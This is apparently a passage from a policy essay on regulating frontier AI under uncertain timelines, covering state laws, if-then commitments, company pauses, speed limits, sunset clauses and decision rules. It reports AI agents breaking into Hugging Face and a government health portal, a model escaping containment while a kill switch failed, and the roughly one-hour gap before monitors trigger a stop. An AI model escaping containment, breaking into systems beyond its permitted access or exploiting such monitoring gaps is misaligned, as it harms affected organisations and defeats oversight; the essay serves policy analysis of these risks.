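Waiting has also left AI companies in control of the evidence. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models under development have broken out at companies that chose not to disclose it. A reporting law passed in 2027 would not recover those records. After the July break-in, OpenAI let outside investigators study events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state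 policy by about two years.

We can't know whether an audit would have prevented the break-in, and most people who make that claim supported the bill at the time. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His objection looks stronger now than it did then, because Anthropic's disclosure about training compute partly supports it. He then signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ threshold but does not require the audits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic has since proposed that the law require independent reviews of developers' risk reports.

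The fight over state AI laws shows how a policy of waiting can become a detailed, long-term commitment. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said this ban would prevent a patchwork of premature rules. The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

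A ten-year moratorium would have lasted until 2035. Ord's forecast puts the chance that transformative AI arrives before then at roughly 40%. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast puts the chance that AI as good as top experts arrives before January 2033 at 63%. Congress could have repealed the moratorium, but its members would have had to agree to do so, and in September 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. A legislator who thought it was too early to regulate AI would also have had good reason to oppose the moratorium, because it was too early to know that states should not regulate it.

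California, New York and Illinois have meanwhile enacted laws on the most advanced models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, which all involve transparency, safety plans and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, says that California's law inspired the other two and that the choices California makes now will shape how it manages risk for years. This is a benefit if the choices are good, but several legislatures may have to fix a badly drafted definition.

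### Being early and being specific

The level of detail in a rule matters as well as its timing, though people often discuss premature regulation as if being early were the only problem. An early rule need not be detailed, and a detailed rule can fail almost as soon as it takes effect.

Suppose a rule works only while certain assumptions hold, such as assumptions about which companies lead the field or how they train their models. Suppose each assumption has a 10% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the rule still works when transformative AI arrives.

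| Assumptions behind the rule | AI arrives in 2 years | AI arrives in 9 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 39% |
| Three | 53% | 6% |
| Five | 35% | 1% |

A legislature that expects transformative AI in two years can include some detail in a rule, because cutting the rule's assumptions from three to one makes it only about one and a half times as likely to work. If AI is nine years away, the same cut makes the rule more than six times as likely to work. A long timeline is therefore a strong argument against detailed rules but a much weaker one against general rules. A detailed rule may also do some good before it fails, which the table does not include.

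California defined a reportable incident too narrowly, and the definition did not cover the Hugging Face break-in seven months after the law took effect. That failure had nothing to do with how soon anyone expected transformative AI. A broader duty to report whenever an AI system breaks into another organisation's computers would have covered the break-in, and it would probably still make sense in 2035. The compute thresholds and the first export rule on chip connections also failed because of their details, since each relied on a technical fact that companies could change.

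General rules also have drawbacks. Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, which is easier to determine from a threshold like 10²⁶ than from a phrase like "dangerous model". A broad duty to report produces many unnecessary reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 does not aim to cover every cyberattack that affects an AI company. If officials have to decide case by case, the results depend heavily on how good those officials are.

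Ord's concern about the export controls is that they gave China a reason to build its own chips and 13 years to do it. The Commerce Department could not have solved this problem by describing the chips more precisely. Careful wording would not protect a warning's credibility either. An alarm raised in 2026 about AI that arrives in 2040 leaves people 14 years to stop listening, even if it names no date.

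A government that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive therefore has more to fear from an early measure that provokes a lasting reaction than from one that goes out of date. It can replace an obsolete compute threshold with a new statute, but it can't undo a chip industry that a rival has built in response to an early measure. It may still be slow to replace the threshold. Parliament took 31 years to free light motor vehicles from the red-flag rules.

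## Commitments that can be revised

A government can make its commitments easier to revise by planning for changes when it first acts. It can build an institution before deciding how to use it, try a measure on a small scale, agree in advance what evidence would make it act, or set a limit that it adjusts as it learns more.

### What to build before it is needed

The usual argument for preparing early is that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared. As Sarma and colleagues present it, if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have paid for experts and testing laboratories sooner than it had to.

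Sarma and colleagues also give the case against acting early. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones. Early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can discourage research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. The argument for acting early can also justify almost any precaution, since there is always some small chance of disaster.

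So the asymmetry is a good reason to set up a testing laboratory but a much weaker reason to pass a ban. Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines.

| Policy | When to act | Dependence on timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing, tracking of trends, international forums | Now | Useful whenever AI arrives |
| Research funding, computing infrastructure, training | Continuously | None, in their view |
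| Safety and security requirements | When a system shows a dangerous ability, even before release | Strict requirements now assume a short timeline |
| Help for displaced workers | When job losses or wage effects appear | Waiting to see assumes a long timeline |

The second row is doubtful because public money for AI research may make transformative AI arrive sooner. Someone who fears that it is coming too soon would not call this spending safe on every forecast.

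Sarma and colleagues point out a problem with the last row. A government can wait for job losses before paying out more in benefits, but the system for paying those benefits takes years to build. Similarly, officials can't respond to a dangerous ability before a model's release unless they already have access to the model and staff who know how to test it.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI with nuclear safety and public health, where institutions learned to work together over decades. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. No similar rule applied when an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, and the government heard about it three months later.

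Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for particular emergencies, such as a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations each relying on the other to act first.

Companies have little reason to build this capacity on their own, because they would pay for it while everyone shared the benefit. Mengesha also cites experiments in which people could pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was. With a registry, companies could see what the others intend to do, though they still would not know where the danger point for AI is.

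The ability to halt an AI system also needs testing in advance. When an OpenAI research model escaped its restricted environment in September 2026, the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the stopping system the company announced in November, which covers all the research computing in which models produce output and cuts off that output if the system breaks down.

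The system may take 35 seconds to stop a model, which is a small part of the total delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. If those targets still apply, an agent could keep working for about an hour before anyone gave the order to stop it.

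Preparation is harder to sustain on a long timeline because it costs money for as long as people have to wait. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, live monitoring becomes occasional check-ins. A testing body is more likely to last until 2045 if it has useful work to do on the products of 2027.

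### Trying a measure on a small scale

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to install AI throughout its business. At first, it can deploy the AI, run a small pilot, or wait. The AI then improves by an uncertain amount. If the company waited or ran a pilot, it can decide afterward whether to deploy.

In the model, the company's earnings equal its skill at using AI multiplied by the AI's quality. Tewari's example starts with a skill of 0.8 and a quality of 1, so deploying now earns 0.8 in the first period. Deployment costs 2, which the company can't get back. Quality is expected to rise to 1.8, but a system built around today's AI captures only part of the improvement. A pilot costs 0.12 and earns nothing, but it raises the company's skill to 1.2.

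A company that has only waited should deploy later if quality turns out to be above 2.5, which has a probability of about 5% under Tewari's assumptions. After a pilot, quality only has to be above 1.67, which has a probability of about 57%. The pilot therefore makes the company much more likely to have a good use for the later AI.

| Expected quality later | Share of improvement an installed system captures | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
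|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

When expected quality is 1.8, the pilot is better than waiting if it costs less than about 0.22. It is also better than deploying now, unless an installed system would capture more than about 48% of the improvement. The last row shows that faster progress can be a reason to run a pilot now before committing later.

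The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI. The basic model also assumes that the company will have time to use what it learns, which is doubtful if transformative AI arrives soon. In the first row of the table, the pilot is better than waiting only if the chance of having enough time is above about 54%. If the lessons take five years to apply, that chance is 80% on Ord's forecast, so the pilot is better, but slightly under 50% on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, so waiting is better.

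A legislature can also use a pilot, for example by trying out an inspection scheme on a few companies. In the earlier example of a rule that costs 20 units, waiting cost 10.8 on average when there was a 20% chance that the harm would come before the rule took effect. If a pilot lowers the cost of the eventual rule to 15, waiting costs 9.6, so the pilot is worth 1.2. If it also trains inspectors and halves the chance that the rule comes too late, waiting costs 7.05 and the pilot is worth 3.75, mostly because the legislature can act faster later.

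Tewari stresses that a pilot is valuable only if its lessons still apply after the technology changes. Inspectors who learn to question a laboratory's staff and read its records can use those skills on the next model, but if they learn only the quirks of one chatbot, they will soon have to start again. Tewari also recommends deciding beforehand what result would lead to full adoption and what would end the pilot, so that it doesn't go on indefinitely.

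In 2026, OpenAI ran something like a pilot by letting some staff use a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), this revealed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

Tewari assumes that a company can lose no more than the cost of the pilot, which may be false for a dangerous AI system. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, with safeguards reduced so that researchers could test the agents fully. Because the trial itself can cause this kind of damage, a laboratory needs reliable ways to contain and stop a system before it can treat a trial as a small risk.

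### If-then commitments

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance will set off a review or a measure. Holden Karnofsky popularised the idea for AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to put specified safeguards in place if a model has a particular dangerous ability, and to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure users could not easily get it to do so.

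These promises don't depend on a date. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 can sign the same one, though the second person expects more time to pass before it requires them to do anything.

Companies had started making such promises before Karnofsky's paper. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with a framework for grading the risk of its models. OpenAI's head of preparedness presented the framework as an attempt to make the subject more scientific (Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023)).

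The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

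The most demanding promise in Anthropic's original policy was to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published plans and regular risk reports.

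There were earlier signs of this problem. Mengesha notes that Anthropic had already allowed itself to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without similar safeguards. A company that expects to lose its lead by stopping has good reason to want such a clause, but the clause makes the promise weakest in a close race, when people are most likely to need it.

OpenAI's Critical trigger has now been met. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that its Astra model might be able to carry out cyberattacks at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

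OpenAI acted before the confirmation. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for some training and for evaluations. It had taken a similar approach the previous December, when it said it would plan as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*). Acting on a suspicion makes up for some of the time that testing takes. The trigger required stronger safeguards but did not prevent a launch, and OpenAI had launched Astra by 11 September.

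### What made OpenAI pause

Accidents prompted OpenAI's pauses in 2026 at least as much as its thresholds did. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, for the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs. It said it slowed down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, and that the new security work had caused great cost and delay.

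The company also admitted that it needed to go beyond its existing framework. Before the break-in, its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. An if-then commitment can't protect against a danger that nobody anticipated when setting its conditions.

The pauses show that a company can stop part of its work and restart it in stages. A company can therefore reasonably pause on much weaker evidence than would justify a permanent ban. If pausing a run for a day costs $1 million and failing to stop a real escape would cost $100 million, the company should pause whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%.

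A pause helps only if the company fixes the problem during it. The August pause did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this time the company said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. Such a condition is better than a fixed number of days, but OpenAI still decides for itself when it is confident.

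In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the burden of proof in if-then commitments, which require evidence before a developer has to stop. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous.

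### Whether RAND's triggers have been met

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers, either of which would give governments a reason to revise plans that assume a long timeline. One is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, and the other is the automation of more than half of AI research.

AI has arguably met the first trigger, depending on how one reads it. Redwood Research concluded in 2026 that AI could often complete massive software tasks when the results were easy to verify. METR's test in May was stricter. It required 80% reliability, and it put the length of tasks AI could complete at 3.1 hours. Two working weeks is 80 hours, about 26 times as long. If task length keeps growing sixfold every half-year, as it roughly did before May, AI would reach 80 hours at that reliability around April 2027. Sarma and colleagues don't specify how reliable the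 AI must be or how easy the work may be to check, so two officials could disagree about whether AI has met the trigger.

The second trigger is harder to check because companies don't publish a standard measure of how much of their research AI does. The estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast allows a rough calculation. If AI does its share of the work instantly and everything else takes as long as before, that speed-up means AI has taken over about 41% of the work. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration gives a share of about 20% to 60%. The true share could be higher, because AI's part also takes some time. So Anthropic may already have met the trigger without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it.

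Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to track the automation of their own research, but may be reluctant to share the results because they face competition and fear regulation. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, perhaps with a government's help.

Some forecasters, such as Lifland and colleagues in November, have reacted roughly as the triggers require. Governments have responded more to break-ins than to automation. By August, American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill amid a series of security incidents (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). In September, as Condon reported, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but then said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

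Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, yet no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. They therefore advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people can't specify the right threshold or the right response far enough ahead.

In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) takes the opposite view for government bodies that use AI. He wants certain AI capabilities or patterns of incidents to automatically trigger tighter access, independent review or suspension. He recommends reviewing the rules every three or six months whatever happens. He synthesized the proposal from other people's work and has not tested it.

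Whether a trigger should act automatically probably depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Suspending one AI tool in one ministry for a week does little harm, so it can be automatic, but an automatic nationwide ban could do a great deal of harm if the test behind it were faulty. For a decision that large, the trigger could instead require a named official to publish an assessment within, say, 30 days. RAND's triggers have no such official, so nobody is responsible for noticing when AI meets them.

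### A limit on speed

A speed limit slows development from the start, whereas a trigger takes effect only after someone detects a problem. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap on how far a company may develop or deploy a technology in each period. The regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives, and the company can always go more slowly.

The model combines learning through use, as in Gans's model, with learning over time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's. In the model, expansion is irreversible. The company is willing to take more risk than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know exactly what else the company knows.

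Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in their model, the regulator should set the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with the evidence it has. This guarantees the best possible worst-case outcome, whatever the company knows and however much it favours risk.

Suppose expanding a technology benefits society by 10 units if the technology is safe and harms it by 30 if it is dangerous, but the company bears only 10 of the 30 units of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of danger is 20%, so expansion is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units to society on average, and the regulator allows it.

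Now suppose the company has a one-in-ten chance of privately finding evidence that raises the probability of danger to 60%. It would then choose not to expand, because expanding would lose it 2 units on average. Society would lose 14 on average, so the company's caution raises society's average gain from 2 to 3.4. If a company that cares too little about harm still wants to slow down, society should want it to slow down too.

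The company might instead find evidence that puts the danger at 40%. It would still expand, although society would prefer it not to. But the regulator's 20% estimate already averages in such cases, so society does no worse overall than it would if the company knew nothing extra.

The second result is about whether the regulator will keep to its policy. Several policies may offer the same guarantee at the start, but when the technology can take only a limited number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon for something clearly better. For instance, if the regulator had promised to reward companies for expanding up to the limit, it would later do better to cancel the reward, because a company that holds back probably has a good reason.

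A policy that depends on future officials keeping an unwelcome promise may not last. In the model, changing the cap in response to evidence is part of the policy, so the regulator can do it without breaking a promise.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to see how far the technology has advanced, enforce the cap completely, and want what is best for society. The model also has only one company, whereas a real company under a cap may have rivals in a country without one. The "worst case" covers only what the company knows and wants, so the guarantee does not cover the harm if the regulator badly underestimates the danger and sets the cap too high.

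Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it. For now, a company can set a limit only for itself, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest run until smaller ones had produced evidence. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, though agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI has also called for governments to help companies pace development. A company that agreed to a voluntary limit could still abandon it if it fell behind.

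A speed limit on AI progress suits people who disagree about timelines. If progress is slow, a limit set well above its pace never takes effect and requires little beyond monitoring. If progress is fast, the limit takes effect early and gives society more time to respond.

Limiting how fast AI systems grow also reduces the damage from slow measurement. Suppose safety tests take three months. If a company scales up its AI tenfold each year, the AI will be about 1.8 times as large by the time the results arrive. With a limit of threefold growth a year, it will be about 1.3 times as large, so the results will better describe the company's current system. But officials would first have to choose what to measure, and a limit on training compute would miss progress from better algorithms, as the fixed thresholds did.

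### When a company moves its own threshold

Sceptics of if-then commitments expect companies to raise a threshold when they reach it. Anthropic's third policy gives them some support, because the company's models had become much more capable by the time it dropped its promise to pause. Companies also keep the right to rewrite their rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, says the company will update it as its processes and legal requirements change.

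Revising a commitment can strengthen it. After the July break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its security, and a rule against all changes would have blocked those improvements. It makes more sense to let a company tighten its rules immediately, but loosen them only after an outside review and a waiting period, and never for a model it is already testing. The company could still correct a threshold that was too strict, but it couldn't loosen one just to release its next product.

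Mengesha suggests that companies could also put up money that they lose if they fail to act when a trigger is met. The sum would have to be large. If a company would lose $1 billion from a three-month delay, it won't wait just to keep a $100 million bond. Someone outside the company would also have to decide whether the trigger had been met. Otherwise, the company could keep the money by disputing the test.

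Triggers that are too sensitive cause false alarms. Mengesha warns that these damage the credibility of a rule and create pressure to relax it. Companies would then have a reasonable argument for moving the threshold, but one that would be hard to tell from an excuse.

### Laws that expire

A legislature can make itself reconsider a law in two ways. A *review clause* requires officials to examine the law by a certain date, but leaves it in force. A *sunset clause* makes the law expire unless the legislature renews it.

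A sunset clause gets rid of bad rules that nobody would otherwise bother to repeal, and it may win over legislators who would not vote for a permanent law. But it also makes a law easier to end, because opponents only have to prevent a majority from renewing it, rather than win a majority to repeal it. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

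AI companies would have a strong reason to lobby at every renewal, and the people the law protects are less organised. Suppose an AI law comes up for renewal every three years and has an 80% chance of passing each time. The law is certain to be in force if transformative AI arrives in two years, but has only a 51% chance of surviving the three renewals before an arrival in ten years. A sunset clause is therefore most harmful on a long timeline, even though a long timeline is the best argument for having one.

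A legislature can reduce this problem by putting expiry dates on exemptions instead of protections. For example, a law could require incident reports from every large AI developer but exempt certain kinds of model for three years. If the legislature did nothing, the exemption would end and the duty to report would cover those models too. Companies that wanted to keep the exemption would have to provide evidence that the exemption was safe. This works best for duties that are cheap to comply with, since companies would have to pay for any mistake until the legislature corrected it.

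Review clauses are less vulnerable to lobbying because the law stays in force by default, but legislators can ignore the review. California's SB 53, for example, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can act on them.

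## Choosing when the dates stay unknown

A legislature that can revise its laws still has to decide what to do first, and may have to do so without knowing whether transformative AI is two years away or thirty. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. The rules lead to different decisions mainly because they use probabilities differently.

### Four plans and three rules

Suppose a government has four options. It can commit to an emergency programme built around today's leading companies, which works best if AI arrives soon. It can prepare generally by training inspectors and drafting laws, or it can wait. It can also put half its effort into the emergency programme and hold the other half back. The table gives an invented payoff for each option if AI arrives soon, midway or late, followed by the figures that the rules compare.

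| Plan | Soon | Midway | Late | Expected value at 30%, 40%, 30% | Expected value at 25%, 40%, 35% | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 100 | 40 | 0 | 46 | 41 | 0 | 80 |
| Prepare | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 80 | 44 | 48 | 0 | 100 |
| Half commit, half wait | 50 | 45 | 40 | 45 | 44.5 | 40 | 50 |

*Expected value* is the average payoff, weighted by the probability of each date. If the chances of soon, midway and late arrival are 30%, 40% and 30%, committing is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 + 0.3 × 0 = 46, more than any other plan. If five percentage points move from soon to late, waiting becomes the best plan, at 48. The rule requires probabilities good enough for the government to act on, and few forecasters would claim to be accurate to within five points.

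Under *maximin*, the government picks the plan whose worst payoff is highest. Of the three undivided plans, it picks preparation, because committing and waiting can each have a payoff of zero.

The *regret* of a plan is how much less it yields than the best plan for the actual arrival date. If AI arrives soon, the best plan yields 100 and preparation yields 40, so preparation has a regret of 60. Its regret is 10 if AI arrives midway and 40 if AI arrives late. Under *minimax regret*, the government picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Among the undivided plans, that is again preparation.

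Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so moving five percentage points of probability from one date to another doesn't change their results. The government only has to say which dates are possible.

### What the cautious rules ignore

Under both cautious rules, a date that counts as possible has the same effect on the choice whether its probability is 1% or 60%. If the chance of soon arrival were 1% and the chance of late arrival 59%, waiting would have an expected value of 67 and preparing would have an expected value of 40. A government using either cautious rule to choose among the undivided plans would still prepare.

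Maximin also ignores how much a plan could achieve. Even if committing had a payoff of 1,000 when AI arrives soon, a government using maximin would still prepare, because committing could still yield nothing. Under minimax regret, the size of the gain matters, and the government would choose committing over the other undivided plans once that payoff passed 120. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of economists' models of climate policy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

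But minimax regret has its own flaw, because a plan that the government rejects can change its choice among the other plans. Suppose an official proposes a plan with a payoff of 150 if AI arrives late, 0 if it arrives midway and −20 if it arrives soon. The new plan has a maximum regret of 120, so the government rejects it. But the best payoff for late arrival is now 150 rather than 80, which raises the maximum regret of preparation to 110. Waiting still has a maximum regret of 100, so a government choosing among the undivided plans should now wait instead of preparing.

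Giving every date the same probability doesn't avoid these problems, because the advice then depends on how the dates are divided. With three dates and a one-in-three chance of each, committing is best. But if the government splits late arrival into "the 2040s" and "after 2050" and gives each of the four dates a one-in-four chance, waiting is best.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out a different approach, *robust decision making*, in their 2003 RAND study *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts start with plans rather than a forecast. They use a computer to test each plan against many varied, plausible futures, look for those where it does badly, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. A robust plan has small regret across a wide range of futures and by several standards of success.

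Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change. His method is meant to improve decisions without first improving predictions. In an early application, he compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 simulated futures and found that combining them was more robust than using either alone.

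Analysts can leave probabilities until the end, and then ask how much they would have to change to alter the conclusion. In the table, if the chance of midway arrival stays at 40%, committing has a higher expected value than waiting once the chance of soon arrival passes about 29%. Officials who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 29%.

If the government will accept a regret of no more than 50, only the half-and-half plan stays within that limit on all three dates, since each undivided plan exceeds it on one. Analysts would also look for better plans that are not yet in the table. For example, the government might prepare now and commit only if an agreed trigger is met. Suppose this plan scores 70 if AI arrives soon and the trigger works, 20 if AI arrives soon and the trigger fails, 45 if AI arrives midway, and 60 if it arrives late. The plan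 then has the highest expected value under both sets of probabilities if the trigger has more than about a one-in-three chance of working.

A government that strictly followed maximin or minimax regret would reject this plan however reliable the trigger was, because the plan's worst payoff is 20 and its maximum regret is 80. Analysts using robust decision making would instead look for ways the trigger could fail and try to fix them.

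The method still depends on which futures the analysts include. The 2003 RAND study advises including doubtful ones, since leaving out an important future does more damage than including an impossible one. If the result depends on a doubtful future, the analysts should examine that future and remove it if it is implausible. But calling a future implausible is a rough judgement about its probability, so the method reduces the need for probabilities but doesn't eliminate it.

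Lempert and his co-authors also accept that robustness does not suit everyone. People who find their present situation intolerable may care most about the few futures in which they could make large gains. For example, someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone on the current course has little use for a plan that does reasonably well in most futures if humanity still goes extinct in them.

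Sarma and colleagues think governments should prepare for early AGI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They add that tools made for a difficult scenario often work in easier ones too.

### Who can divide their effort

In the table, the half-and-half plan is never worse than preparation, and it is better if AI arrives soon or midway. So a funder who faces these payoffs and can divide its money has no reason to choose preparation. By adjusting the shares, it can slightly raise its minimum payoff or slightly lower its maximum regret. If it puts 44% into the short-timeline plan and holds back the rest, it gets at least 44 whatever the date. If it puts 56% into that plan instead, its maximum regret falls to about 45.

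If payoff is proportional to effort, splitting effort between the two plans never has a higher expected value than the better plan, because the split's payoff is an average of the two. A split can do better if the first part of an effort achieves more than the last. For example, suppose half the effort earns 71% of the full payoff, as it would if results grew with the square root of spending. With a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives soon, an even split then has an expected value of about 64, compared with 46 for committing fully to one plan.

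Other efforts are worth little until they are complete. Half a treaty may be worth nothing, and a researcher can't split her career between becoming a senior official and working at a laboratory. For people who can't divide their efforts, preparation may be the only choice in the table that is safe whenever transformative AI arrives. But a group of a hundred researchers can divide the work, with some planning for early arrival and others for late.

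Small changes in the payoffs would reverse much of this. If preparation had a payoff of 50 rather than 40 on every date, it would have the highest expected value under both sets of probabilities. Committing would tie with waiting under the second set if it had a payoff of 20 rather than 0 when AI arrives late, perhaps because the government could reuse part of the programme. The table also treats preparation as a separate plan, although trained inspectors and a drafted law would make a later commitment more effective.

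### Hedging and betting

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026) starts with how officials react when an expert tells them that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. He expects many of them to assume the date they prefer, as long as some expert finds it credible. He thinks this is irresponsible because officials have to allow for the other credible dates too.

He extended his volcano comparison in *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview published that August. If the volcano may erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan. If it may take ten years, the town also has time to build earthworks to divert the lava. A mayor who makes only the evacuation plan wastes that time if the eruption comes late.

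Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, by giving it more effort than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. He thinks AI safety specialists already hedge strongly and may have started to bet on early arrival, though he isn't sure because it is hard to see everything the field is doing. In the interview, he called governments' neglect of early arrival the bigger mistake.

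If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work, as in Cotton-Barratt's formula, a field does best when the share of its work on each scenario matches that scenario's probability. With a 20% chance of early arrival, 20% of the work should go to that scenario. Another hour of work then does the same expected good whichever scenario it goes to. A field that gives one scenario a larger share than this is, roughly, betting on it rather than hedging.

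Now suppose the same percentage increase in work does twice as much good if AI arrives early, because society is less prepared. The best share of work to put into early arrival is then 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33%. Moving from 20% to 33% is a hedge. On these assumptions, a field that put 60% of its work into early arrival would be betting on it. But if early arrival has a 50% chance, the best share is 67%, and 60% is slightly too little. Ord and someone with a shorter timeline could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same field is hedging or betting.

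Ord's other advice concerns what people would regret if AI took longer. He wants people to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the leading companies and governments, since others may be in charge by 2035. He also suggests listing the projects people would wish someone had started if they turned out to have 10 or 15 years.

### Ord's objection to minimising regret

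*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the August interview, lists "choosing a plan that minimises regret rather than maximises impact" as a common mistake. In the interview, Ord imagines finishing a book after three and a half years, only for transformative AI to arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel awful, but he thinks people give too much weight to the chance of feeling "like a chump" and too little to the book's expected value.

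He is objecting to a feeling, whereas minimax regret measures how much good a person fails to do. The two can favor different choices. Suppose a quick project does one unit of good whenever AI arrives, and a book does three units if it is finished before AI arrives and none otherwise. An author who dreads wasting years will choose the quick project. Minimax regret favors the book, because its maximum regret is one unit and the quick project's is two.

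Ord's objection sometimes also applies to the formal rule. On his forecast, the book only has to do 1.25 times as much good as the quick project to be worth writing, but under minimax regret it has to do more than twice as much. An author whose book falls between those figures gives up expected impact by following the rule.

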